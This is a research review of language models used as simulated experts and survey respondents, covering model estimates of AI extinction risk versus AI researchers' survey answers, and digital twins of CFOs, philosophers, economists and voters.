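Even if the benchmark results hold up completely, they would support the risk estimates only weakly. A hidden benchmark score lies between 0 and 100%, comes from a fixed set of tasks, and can be compared with dozens of similar scores. The number of future ransomware gangs has no upper limit and no similar figures to compare with, and it depends on how people react to profits, arrests and better defences. Benchmark prediction most resembles the questions on which simulated and human panels already agree.

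The paper's own results are the clearest evidence against the inference. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 predicted benchmark scores almost equally well, with Brier scores (a standard measure of error in probability forecasts) of 0.129 and 0.128 across the three benchmarks. Yet one model's estimate was 27 attackers and the other's was 175. At least one of these numbers must be badly wrong, and the benchmark test can't be used to tell which. Lorenz and Fritz present the test as a necessary condition for taking an estimator seriously, and it can serve that purpose by screening out poor estimators.

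Agreement with the human experts doesn't show that a simulated panel is accurate either, because the experts can be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* covers a randomised trial of whether language models help people carry out laboratory tasks relevant to biological risk. The median forecast of how much they would help in mid-2025 was 27%, while the trial's result was 5%. Biosecurity and virology experts were less accurate than superforecasters. Cybersecurity may be different, but GPT-5.1's lower uplift estimates or Claude's higher ones could still prove more accurate than the human experts'.

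It is becoming possible to check some of these answers. When the human experts answered in 2025, an AI system that could solve nearly all of Cybench was hypothetical, and the best result was about 60%. By March 2026, the public results that Lorenz and Fritz use included a score of 93%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Murray and colleagues argue that if a risk model predicts ten times the damage and real losses barely change, its builders should revise it. The comparison will be imperfect because defences have also changed and many victims never report an attack. But forecasts of 12,000 and 157,500 attacks a year are far enough apart that even poor incident data could help to decide between them.

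## What language models and AI researchers say about extinction

Experts disagree far more about whether AI will cause human extinction than about how often one step of a cyberattack succeeds, so the extinction question is a harder test of whether language models reflect disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares 241 language models' answers to this question with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The typical language model answered about 10%, which would also be an ordinary answer from a researcher. But the language models' answers varied only about a fifth as much as the researchers' did.

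Kauk gave the language models no personas, so the answers are the models' defaults, not those of a simulated panel.

### The two distributions

The language models and the AI researchers answered the same question, word for word, from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. They estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each language model also had to give a range it was 90% confident contained the true probability, choose the most likely cause from a list of four, and explain its answer in up to 150 words.

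Kauk queried nearly all the general-purpose models listed on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many companies. The models came from 33 developers. Many have several reasoning settings, which control how much reasoning they write before answering. Kauk ran every model five times at each of its settings on November 6, 2026. The 3,330 calls cost about $35.

| | Language models (2026) | AI researchers (2023) |
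|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |
| Middle 90% | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

The language models' median is twice the researchers', but their mean is more than a third lower. This is possible because half of the researchers' answers lie between 0% and 5%, while the rest range from 5% to 100%. If five researchers answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%, for example, their median would be 5%, but the 60% answer would raise their mean to 16.2%. If five language models answered 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 15%, their median would be 10% and their mean would be close to it, at 10.2%, because no answer is far from the rest.

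An analyst who used language models in place of researchers would therefore overestimate the typical researcher's estimate of extinction risk and underestimate the researchers' mean. No single adjustment, such as halving every answer, would correct both errors.

About 47% of the researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, so the language models' usual answer is close to the median researcher's. But about one researcher in twenty, or some 66 people, answered 70% or more, and at least as many answered 0%. No language model averaged exactly 0% at any setting, and only about one in twenty averaged more than 15.8%. A panel with the models' distribution would leave out the researchers who think catastrophe is the most likely outcome and those who rule it out.

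The language models agree with one another partly because Kauk averaged five answers for each model's figure, which removes some random variation, whereas each researcher answered once. Kauk puts the reliability of a single answer at 0.54, meaning that a little over half of the variation reflects lasting differences between models and settings. At that reliability, the models' single answers would have a standard deviation of roughly 5.8 points, and the researchers' standard deviation would still be four times as large.

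Lorenz and Fritz advise using the gap between language models as a measure of uncertainty. Kauk's sample covers a large part of the market, but its models differ far less about extinction than researchers do. An analyst who followed the advice on this question would report far too much agreement.

### How solid the human figures are

The human figures come from a survey that Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% of those they reached took part. To see how much wording mattered, they randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. They also asked everyone to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad, of AI that outperforms humans at every task.

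| Outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the wording evidently changed the answers. In the last row, where researchers had to spread 100% over five outcomes, their mean for the worst one was 9%, slightly below the language models' 10.2%. Kauk's finding that language models fall below the human mean therefore depends on the format of the question.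 The researchers' wide disagreement depends less on the format, with a standard deviation of between 22 and 26 points for all three direct versions.

The people who declined may also have differed from those who answered. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and refused to take part because he thought many assumed an existential-risk perspective. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's lead researcher, replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%, so people already worried about AI can't account for that figure. If sceptics did stay away, the true median is lower, and the language models'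 estimates are further from it.

The human answers are also three years older than the language models'. Researchers' views on extinction barely changed between 2022 and 2023. The mean answer to Kauk's question rose from 15.7% to 16.2% and the median stayed the same, even though the year by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Their views may have changed more since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, about 35% told Grace and colleagues that slower progress would make them most optimistic, though that was a different question. Researchers' median could now be nearer to 10%, but it is much less likely that their disagreement has shrunk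 to a fifth of what it was.

The choice of respondents can matter more than any of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event gave a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of the question before the event began. The audience had chosen to attend, so it doesn't represent any other group, but it shows that real groups with that outlook exist, and the default answers of language models are far from that figure.

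### What changes a language model's answer

More expensive models tended to give higher estimates of the risk. After adjusting for other characteristics, Kauk estimates that a typical model's answer would be 7.0% if it cost $0.03 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and 13.2% if it cost $16. Kauk uses price as a rough stand-in for capability. Switching a simulated panel to a cheap language model to save money could therefore nearly halve the estimated risk.

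Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did, though their estimates were no higher or lower. The standard deviation of the estimates was 5.5 points among models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 among those released on or after that date. If this trend continues, adding the latest models to a panel will bring in less and less disagreement.

More reasoning hardly changed the best estimate either, but it widened the range around it, mostly upwards. Compared with the medium setting, the top of the 90% range was 2.7 points higher at the maximum setting and 1.5 points lower with no reasoning. Newer models also gave higher upper limits. Some of the uncertainty therefore appears within each answer instead of between answers, and an analyst who collects only best estimates will miss it. But a model's estimate of 10% with a wide range only includes the possibility that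 the risk is high, so it is not equivalent to a 70% estimate from a researcher who believes the risk is high and can argue for it.

The language models' answers were even more alike on the cause. On average, 88% of a model's answers named loss of control over AI, and 221 of the 241 models gave that answer in most of their runs. Competitive pressure between companies or countries averaged 10%, organisational failures 1%, and malicious use close to zero.

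The question's format and wording may exaggerate this agreement. Each model had to choose one cause, so a model that rated loss of control only slightly more likely than a race between developers could still choose it every time. The loss-of-control option also mentioned the "inherent difficulty" of controlling agents far more intelligent than humans, which makes it sound like a likely cause.

Researchers did not choose among these causes, so no human figure is directly comparable to the 88%. Instead, they rated how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In the published version of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that 73% rated AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses as deserving substantial or extreme concern. That scenario ranked above a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals. The two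 results are compatible, because a scenario can deserve concern without being a likely route to extinction. Still, a panel of language models with no personas would hardly mention malicious use, which is a prominent worry among researchers.

### Echo or judgment

The agreement on 10% may arise because language models repeat a blend of what people have published about the risk, or because they partly assess it independently, perhaps with some knowledge of what systems like them can do. Kauk thinks an independent assessment is unlikely but leaves open whether the models have some real understanding of their own capabilities.

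The training data probably included the question or its answers (contamination), since the survey has been public since January 2024 and received wide coverage. A word such as "survey", "experts" or "researchers" appeared in 18% of the explanations. That count is a crude measure of copying, because an explanation could mention safety researchers without relying on anyone's estimate, and a model can repeat a figure without citing its source. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, an exchange between six language models on a software vendor's site, Gemini 3.1 Pro defended a vote for 10% partly by saying that it matched expert surveys like the one by AI Impacts, where the usual median is 5%.

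Averaging would also explain the narrow spread. If each language model in effect averaged the answers of *n* randomly chosen researchers, the standard deviation between models would be

23 / √n

which equals 4.6 points, the figure Kauk found, when *n* is 25. But those averages would centre on 16.2% instead of 10.2%, so the models can't simply be averaging the survey's raw answers. They may be blending its published medians with other well-known numbers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists about 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It also lists 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considers the outcome a lot less likely than nuclear war. At the low end, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100. A blend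 of these could easily come to 10%, but it could also come to 5% or 20%. The echo explanation accounts better for the moderation of the answer than for the exact number.

Post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's manner and values, may contribute too. A developer that rewards balanced answers on controversial subjects would probably discourage estimates of both 0% and 70%. Kauk's sample can't isolate this effect because all its models were made for chat, following instructions or reasoning.

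The best evidence that the estimates reflect judgment is that more expensive models gave higher ones. If more capable models understand better what AI can do, they might well rate it as more dangerous. Kauk also cites research in which language models could to some degree predict which questions they would answer correctly and describe tendencies they had acquired in training. The wider ranges at higher reasoning settings also fit this explanation, since a model that reasons for longer might identify more ways for things to go wrong.

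Each of these findings could also come from models repeating published estimates. A larger model retains more of its training text, and the rise from 7% to 13% moves towards the figures that famous people quote. Longer reasoning may lead a model to draw on more of the published range. The lack of a trend over time is harder to reconcile with judgment. The models Kauk tested were released between May 2023 and November 2026, a period in which AI systems became much more capable. If their estimates rested on their own abilities, it would be surprising for later models to give the same number as earlier ones at a given price, or for extra reasoning to leave the best estimate almost unchanged. On balance, the evidence favours the view that the models are repeating published estimates.

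Kauk suggests testing this by withholding published estimates from training, which only a developer could do. An easier test would be to prompt each language model to give the 2023 survey's figure from memory, then check whether models that give a higher figure also give a higher estimate of their own. Lorenz and Fritz ran a similar recall test for benchmark scores.

Neither explanation, though, is much help in deciding whether to replace a human panel. If the answer echoes what researchers have already said, it adds little to the surveys, and counting it as another expert opinion would count the same researchers twice. If it is the model's own judgment, it may be evidence about the risk itself, but it doesn't show what researchers think.

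### The test that is missing

No published study appears to have taken the obvious next step of giving language models the personas of AI researchers, asking them about extinction or timelines, and comparing the results with a real survey. Lorenz and Fritz's review of simulated Delphi studies lists work on the future of employment, nuclear reactor risks and cybercrime, but none on AI researchers' views.

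Some studies come close to testing whether simulated AI researchers can stand in for real ones. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) includes a prompt about when AI that has reached human level will surpass people in all areas, but the persona is "an expert at predicting future events", not an AI researcher. The virtual experts in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* were general forecasters, and SaferAI's comparison with a human panel covered only cyberattacks. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that answers from simulated security staff matched real survey answers only weakly, which is a reason not to assume that researcher personas would work.

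Kauk's whole experiment cost less than a single $50 payment to a survey respondent, so money isn't the obstacle. The harder problem is deciding what to put in the personas. The backstories that Argyle and colleagues used for voters worked because traits such as party and ideology predict votes well. The traits that Grace and colleagues recorded predict much less about researchers' answers on extinction. Researchers in industry and academia had the same median of 5%. The median was 10% for those who had studied in Asia, compared with 5% for North America and Europe, and 9% for those who had thought a lot about the subject, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. Individual answers run from 0% to 100%, so even a language model that reproduced every group's median perfectly would lose most of the disagreement.

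Better personas would need to include whatever divides researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) suggests one such factor. It found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. A persona can include this limited exposure, but the language model playing it has been trained on the arguments the real person never read, and may not be able to answer as if it hadn't been.

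Separate calls with the same researcher persona might also return the same central number each time, as repeated draws did in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. Asking the model to describe the whole distribution of researchers' answers could work better, but this survey is so well known that it would be hard to tell whether the model was predicting the answers or repeating published results from its training data.

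The designer could instead write the views into the personas, making some alarmed and others dismissive. That would restore the extremes, but the only good source for the proportions is a survey of real researchers. A fair test therefore needs human answers that no language model has seen. AI Impacts ran another round of the survey in 2024, and in October 2025 it described the results as "coming soon". Any answers that are still unpublished would suit this test.

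## Simulated experts in surveys of other professions

Simulated AI researchers have not been tested against a survey of real ones, but simulated finance executives, philosophers, economists and cybersecurity staff have. In these studies, language models often came close to the typical answer in a profession. They were much worse at predicting an individual member's answers, and they usually understated disagreement within the profession. A simulation of finance executives that included each person's earlier answers in the prompt preserved the most disagreement.

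### Who was simulated

Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, used 6,075 answers from chief financial officers (CFOs) of public companies to a quarterly survey between 2002 and 2025. The executives rated their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. For each answer, the researchers told GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, to respond as that executive on that date. The prompt described the company and, if the person had taken part before, listed up to 12 of their ratings from the previous three years. A simulated respondent built from one real person's earlier answers or biography is called a digital twin.

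Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, simulated 277 professional philosophers who had public profiles on the website PhilPeople. Each persona included the philosopher's university, doctorate, specialisms and interests, but none of their views. Seven language models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several small open models, answered 100 questions from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, on subjects from free will to capital punishment.

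In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) asked 15 language models to respond to 885 statements about economic policy as "an expert academic economist" rather than as specific individuals. Panels totaling 179 leading economists had rated the same statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" between 2011 and early 2026.

Giarimpampa and colleagues, in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, studied security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. They ran three tests:

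- Six staff members filled in a questionnaire about AI in their centres, and six language models answered it ten times each as six matching personas.
- The models tried to reproduce the percentages from a published study of 20 practitioners' views on security alarms.
- The models did the same for eight annual industry surveys between 2017 and 2025.

The security study is the weakest evidence of the four. Its comparison of individuals covers only six people, and its language models include GPT-4, GPT-4o and two small Llama models, all well behind those of late 2026. Each model also had to answer for the whole group of experts at once, so one persona's answers could influence the next. The poor results therefore don't show that a current model prompted separately for each persona would do as badly.

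### The typical answer

The simulated CFOs' optimism averaged 56.6, compared with 60.1 for the real CFOs. The two averages also rose and fell together over the years. The simulated average and an index of consumer sentiment together explained 72% of the quarterly variation in the real average. Replacing the simulated average with professional growth forecasts reduced this to 32%.

Simulated physicians also came close to their profession's usual view. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) gave seven language models the personas of 137 physicians and compared the models' rankings of preventive services with real physicians' ranking. The average correlation was 0.83, where 1 means an identical order.

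The language models in the economics study chose the panel's most common answer on 45–65% of the questions. The economists chose it 52% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models exceeded that rate. This makes the models useful for finding the most common view, but a panel of them would have too few dissenters. It would also understate how strongly economists agree, because the models chose "strongly agree" 0.1% of the time and the economists 13%.

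The models did worst on questions that divide a profession. Gürdal and Torul found larger errors where economists disagreed more. For philosophers, the typical error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.11 on a question about other minds, where nearly all agree, and 0.49 on one about immortality. Philosophers' answers about politics, capital punishment and arguments for the existence of God were also hard to predict. Shi and Haupt suggest that answers to such questions depend more on personal conviction than on professional training.

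### How much disagreement is lost

Shi and Haupt report disagreement as variance, while Graham and colleagues use standard deviations. The table converts the philosophers' figures to make the two studies comparable, and also includes Kauk's result on extinction from AI.

| Simulated group | Standard deviation, as a share of the human one |
|---|---|
| CFOs whose earlier answers were in the prompt | 90% |
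| Philosophers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83% |
| All CFOs | 75% |
| Philosophers, GPT-5.1 | 65% |
| CFOs taking part for the first time | 26% |
| Language models without personas, on extinction | 20% |

Averages over many questions can hide a complete loss of disagreement on some of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved the most variation among the philosophers, yet it gave every simulated philosopher the same answer on 10 of the 100 questions.

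The philosophers' figures are approximate. The real philosophers had answered only 19% of the questions on average, while the language models produced usable answers for 36–70% of the same pairs of philosopher and question. Shi and Haupt also ran the models at their least random setting, which tends to give similar personas the same answer even where philosophers with similar careers might disagree.

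Language models agreed with each other more than economists did, even when the models came from different companies. Two economists gave the same answer to a question 39% of the time, while two language models did so 69% of the time. Models from different developers agreed almost as often as models from the same one. On the most contested third of the questions, two models still agreed 61% of the time, compared with 31% for two economists. All the models received the same prompt, with no individual personas. Adding personas might have reduced the agreement somewhat.

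In the security study, Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that the simulated staff gave moderate answers in line with general best practice, whereas the real staff often contradicted one another. But when used to reproduce the views of the 20 practitioners, the models gave too much weight to answers that few practitioners had chosen.

Whether that second test looks like a success depends on the measure. On Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the overall shape of two distributions, the models seemed close to the practitioners. Most did badly on chi-square divergence, which for each option takes

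(simulated share − human share)² / human share

and adds up the results. If 5% of practitioners chose an option and a model gives it 20%, the option contributes 0.45. The same gap of 15 points on an option that half of them chose would contribute only 0.045. A measure of overall similarity can therefore miss a large error in the size of a minority position. With only 20 practitioners, though, one person is 5% of the sample, so part of the mismatch may be chance.

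### Matching a group without matching its members

A language model can get a profession's average right and still be wrong about almost everyone in it. Suppose that each person's answer is

answer = *f*(profile) + individual part

where *f*(profile) is the average answer of people with that profile. A model that knows only the profile makes the smallest errors if it gives everyone *f*(profile). The group average will be right, but the individual part will be missing. If the profile explains a share *R*² of the variation in real answers, the standard deviation of the simulated answers will be √*R*² times the real one.

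For CFOs taking part for the first time, the simulated answers explained about 10% of the variation in the real answers. The formula gives a simulated standard deviation of √0.10, or 32%, of the real one, which is not far from the 26% in the table. Much of the lost disagreement is therefore to be expected from sensible guesses based on little information. Adding random noise would restore the spread but make the guess about each person worse, so improving both requires more information about the individuals.

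The executive's earlier answers provided that information. The simulated ratings explained 33% of the variation with one to three earlier answers and 49% with more than three. Graham and colleagues confirmed this by removing parts of the prompt for a fixed set of 3,594 answers. The company profile and web search together explained 10% of the variation, the executive's own history 31%, and the full prompt 38%.

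The twins' ratings helped modestly to predict the real ones, even after the researchers accounted for the executive's previous rating, their long-run average and the mood that all executives shared that quarter. With those three held constant, a simulated rating 10 points higher went with a real rating about 3 points higher.

The 90% figure for CFOs with a history also looks better than it is. By the formula, good guesses would have had 58–70% of the real standard deviation, so the twins probably exaggerated some of the differences between executives. The twins also did much worse when the question had no fixed scale. Their answers explained only 7% of the variation in executives' forecasts of their own company's revenue growth. The cyber panels had similar difficulty with open-ended quantities.

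*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) reports the same kind of exaggeration in a study of the general public. The study tested two language models on 14,000 personas built from real survey respondents. The models' answers correlated at 0.55 and 0.59 with the estimated typical answer for a profile, compared with 0.44 for real people with that profile. They correlated at only 0.26 and 0.28 with the matching person's answer. Differences between profiles produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's.

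One of those models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced 87% as much total variance as the human respondents, enough to pass a simple check for lost disagreement. But most of that variance came from overstated differences between types of people, and answers varied too little among people of the same type. Asking again does not restore the missing variation either. When Suchecki and Florès asked the same GPT-5-mini personas the same questions three times, the variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that the profile left unexplained.

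The results for the six security professionals were similar, though the sample was tiny. Each language model's answers for a persona overlapped only partly from run to run, but they agreed with one another more than with the real person's answers. Overall similarity to the humans was low for every model and zero for most. More runs would therefore give a more precise estimate of the model's answers for a persona, but would not bring those answers closer to the expert's.

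Resembling a group of experts more than any one of them can even be an advantage when the task is to collect facts. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models' long answers about biomedical papers overlapped more with three experts' combined answers than with any one expert's, partly because the models wrote more, often listing several observations where an expert gave one or two. This breadth helps with a literature review but makes a model a poor substitute for any particular reviewer.

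### Specialists as stereotypes

The philosopher study suggests that when a persona contains a professional label and no opinions, a language model may exaggerate the link between background and views. Among real philosophers, specialism and education predict most views only weakly. The strongest correlation between a background trait and a view was 0.29 in the full survey of 1,785 people and 0.57 in the smaller sample of 277. In GPT-5.1's answers, the correlation between specialising in the philosophy of biology and holding the "biological view" of personal identity was 0.93. The full survey found no significant link between the two, so the model may have relied on their similar wording.

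Other stereotypes had some truth in them. Real specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason, but the simulated specialists were 69 points more likely. Philosophers of religion are far more likely than other philosophers to believe in God, and GPT-5.1's answers accurately reflected this strong link. The comparison with the full survey is more reliable, because the smaller sample contained fewer than five specialists in some of these fields.

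Simulated philosophers' answers to different questions were also too strongly correlated. Shi and Haupt looked for underlying dimensions that could explain many answers at once, as left and right do in politics. Six dimensions explained 22% of the variation among real philosophers and 28–34% among simulated ones. The pattern of correlations was often wrong too. Across pairs of questions, the correlations among real philosophers' answers and those among a model's matched poorly, with a correlation of at most 0.16. Some of that mismatch is noise, because only about 53 real philosophers answered each question. Overly strong correlations also appear in public opinion research. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found that simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's.

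Training on real philosophers' answers did not solve the problem. Shi and Haupt trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,434 answers from 226 philosophers, rewarding it for giving each person's actual position rather than the opposite one. The overall strength of the links between views became more realistic, but the variance fell by about a third, and the model now gave every simulated philosopher the same answer on 15 questions. Shi and Haupt note that the training set may have been too small or the method may favour a single "correct" position.

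### New events and leaked answers

Graham and colleagues had unusually good protection against contamination. Individual executives' answers have never been public, and Duke University's agreement with OpenAI kept the data out of training. But the survey's quarterly results are published, so the match with individual executives is stronger evidence than the match with the average over time.

Knowledge of later events could also help a model guess what executives thought in the past. The researchers told GPT-5.4 to ignore anything after a cutoff date, and used the early 2020 survey to check whether it did. With the cutoff set at February 14, just before the pandemic hit the US economy, neither the twins' optimism nor the real executives' dropped. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because it covers only one quarter and the researchers also told the model to treat earlier answers as a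 strong guide, which would have kept the ratings steady anyway.

Over the whole period, the simulated quarterly averages varied more than the real ones, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points compared with 6.7. The model may therefore overestimate how much economic news changes executives' minds. Web search helped very little, and Google's open model Gemma 4 did about as well without it. But the models' training data probably covered most of these quarters, so the study is weaker evidence of how a twin would react to very recent events.

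In the security study, the models' answers matched practitioners' answers poorly in every year from 2017 to 2025. The match was no better for surveys from before a model's training cutoff, which suggests that the models hadn't memorised the results. It also stayed much the same whichever year the prompt named, so the models didn't track changes in the profession.

In the economics study, the average error of one older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, rose by 0.21 points on the five-point scale for questions asked just after its training data ended, while that of another, Claude 3 Haiku, did not change significantly. Across all 15 models, later questions were slightly harder, but that trend shrank by 74% and lost statistical significance once Gürdal and Torul accounted for how divided and uncertain the economists were. New questions seem to be a problem mainly when the profession has not reached a shared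 view on them.

### What carries over to AI risk

The CFO results suggest that panels such as LEAP, which surveys the same people every month, could use simulated twins to estimate the answers of members who miss a survey. LEAP's organisers hold the kind of personal histories that made the CFO twins work. The one-off survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues provides no such histories. The method also would not help with experts who have never taken part, including sceptics who decline invitations, because twins of first-time respondents showed only a quarter as much disagreement as the real respondents.

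Even for LEAP, the gain may be smaller than for the CFOs. The executives had been answering the same question for over twenty years, while many questions about AI are new. A person's past forecasts of benchmark scores may not help much in predicting their view on a catastrophe. The twins would also need new answers from real people regularly. Graham and colleagues expect that the twins' accuracy would probably decline if the real executives stopped responding.

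Because the field is small, a few experts can make up most of those who hold a minority view, and a specialty may have too few members to check whether simulated ones are realistic. A language model may also reproduce the best-known experts well from memory, but this is little evidence of how it would represent less public ones.

The problem with simulated philosophers is the most directly relevant to AI risk, because the field has public camps. A language model told to answer as an "AI safety researcher" or "machine learning engineer" may give the view that people associate with that label. Yet in the 2023 survey, researchers' extinction estimates differed far more within groups than between them. A simulated panel that exaggerated the gap between camps could have roughly the right total spread even if it included no alarmed engineers or unworried safety researchers. A comparison with real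 experts should therefore measure disagreement within each camp as well as across the whole panel.

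## Simulated respondents in public opinion surveys

Researchers have tested simulations of the general public far more thoroughly than simulations of any profession. National surveys offer thousands of real respondents and hundreds of questions, so researchers can check whether a simulation reproduces who holds which views as well as the average view. As with the professions, language models match the overall split on a question better than they match individuals' answers. They also tend to leave out the dissenters within a group and to combine opinions in ways that real people don't.

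Polling companies are interested in simulated respondents because few people answer polls. According to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, only about 0.5–2% of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. Gallup has begun researching simulated respondents, and other companies have launched similar projects and products. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in how tests of simulated respondents turn out.

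### Early results

According to the summary in Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Argyle and colleagues' silicon samples matched the real participants' votes about 90% of the time. This was a fairly easy test because the backstories included party and ideology.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee and colleagues found that a language model's average answers could resemble those in the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of US voters, but that its answers varied far less than people's. The same prompt also gave different results over three months. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, cite another finding by Bisbee and colleagues, that a trait associated with support for something among real people was sometimes associated with opposition among simulated ones.

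### Totals, groups and individuals

A simulated respondent is useful only if a researcher learns more from it than from existing data. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) therefore compared four language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Llama) with a lookup table. The table predicts that each person will give the most common answer among other people with the same age, sex, education and so on.

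On the US General Social Survey, the lookup table predicted 59% of individual answers correctly. The best language model matched it, and a standard regression reached 62%. On the World Values Survey, with respondents from 63 countries, the table predicted 39% correctly and the best language model 28%. Giving partial credit for near misses did not change the result.

The models were much better at matching the overall distribution of answers, especially when each simulated respondent gave a probability for every possible answer instead of choosing one. Asking for probabilities reduced the error on the US survey from 0.06–0.09 to 0.01–0.02 on the Jensen–Shannon measure, where 0 means that two distributions are identical. It also preserves the less likely answers, which simulated respondents seldom choose.

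Other studies are less favourable even on totals. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), from the Pew Research Center, compares digital twins with high-quality opinion polls and concludes that the twins estimate public opinion poorly. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The choice of questions may partly explain why this result differs from Chen and colleagues'. Language models have had many chances to learn the results of the General Social Survey, which has run since 1972, whereas Pew's test included topical questions.

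Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading language models on ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for groups defined by traits such as sex, income or education were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. Accuracy was lowest for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

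The studies disagree about whether simulated respondents exaggerate or understate the differences between demographic groups. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that Pew's simulated respondents tended to exaggerate them. Chen and colleagues found the same, in one case by a factor of about forty. Verasight's simulated voters understated the differences, and Ratto found both errors, depending on the topic. Because the direction of the error varies, an analyst can't correct every difference by a fixed amount and would need real answers on each topic to know which way to adjust.

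### Groups in which nearly everyone agrees

Pew also found that simulated respondents presented some answers as nearly universal. Li and colleagues measured this kind of homogenisation, the loss of spread when simulated respondents agree more than the people they represent. ("Das Man" in their title is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose opinions people adopt without reflection.)

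They gave GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 two questions from the 2020 ANES, on abortion and on unauthorised immigrants. Each persona combined a sex, a race, a level of education and a religion, which made 395 subgroups with at least one real respondent. Instead of collecting many answers, Li and colleagues used the probability that the model assigned to each option. They then calculated a variation ratio for every subgroup:

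variation ratio = 1 − share giving the most common answer

If 60% of a subgroup choose one answer, 30% another and 10% a third, the ratio is 0.4. Li and colleagues singled out subgroups with a ratio below 0.05, in which more than 95% give the same answer.

On abortion, 40% of the real subgroups were that close to unanimous, compared with 80% of those simulated by GPT-4 and by the largest Llama model. The figure was 40% for the middle-sized Llama model and 30% for the smallest. On immigration, it was 30% for the real subgroups and close to 100% for GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models.

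The human figures exaggerate how much real people agree, because many subgroups are small. The 6,475 respondents are spread over 395 subgroups, an average of 16 in each, and a subgroup with one member is unanimous by definition. The most common answer on abortion has an average share of 77% when every subgroup counts equally, but 56% when larger subgroups count for more. Most people therefore belong to subgroups that are deeply divided on abortion, and the true gap between GPT-4 and the public is probably wider than the gap between 80% and 40%.

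Li and colleagues explain homogenisation with a short calculation. Suppose a share *p* of a group holds one view and the rest hold another, and a model gives the first view with probability *q*. Its chance of matching a randomly chosen member is

*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)

If 60% of respondents hold a view (*p* = 60%), a model that gives that view 60% of the time (*q* = 60%) matches a respondent's answer 52% of the time, while a model that always gives it matches 60% of the time. Whenever one view has a majority, always giving it produces the most matches, so a model that developers optimise for accuracy will drop the minority view.

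This argument fits post-training better than pretraining. Pretraining penalises a model according to the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, so the model does best by giving 60% to something that happens 60% of the time. Post-training rewards whole answers that people or other models prefer, which could more easily favour the majority view. All four models in the study had been post-trained for chat, so the study can't separate the effects of the two stages.

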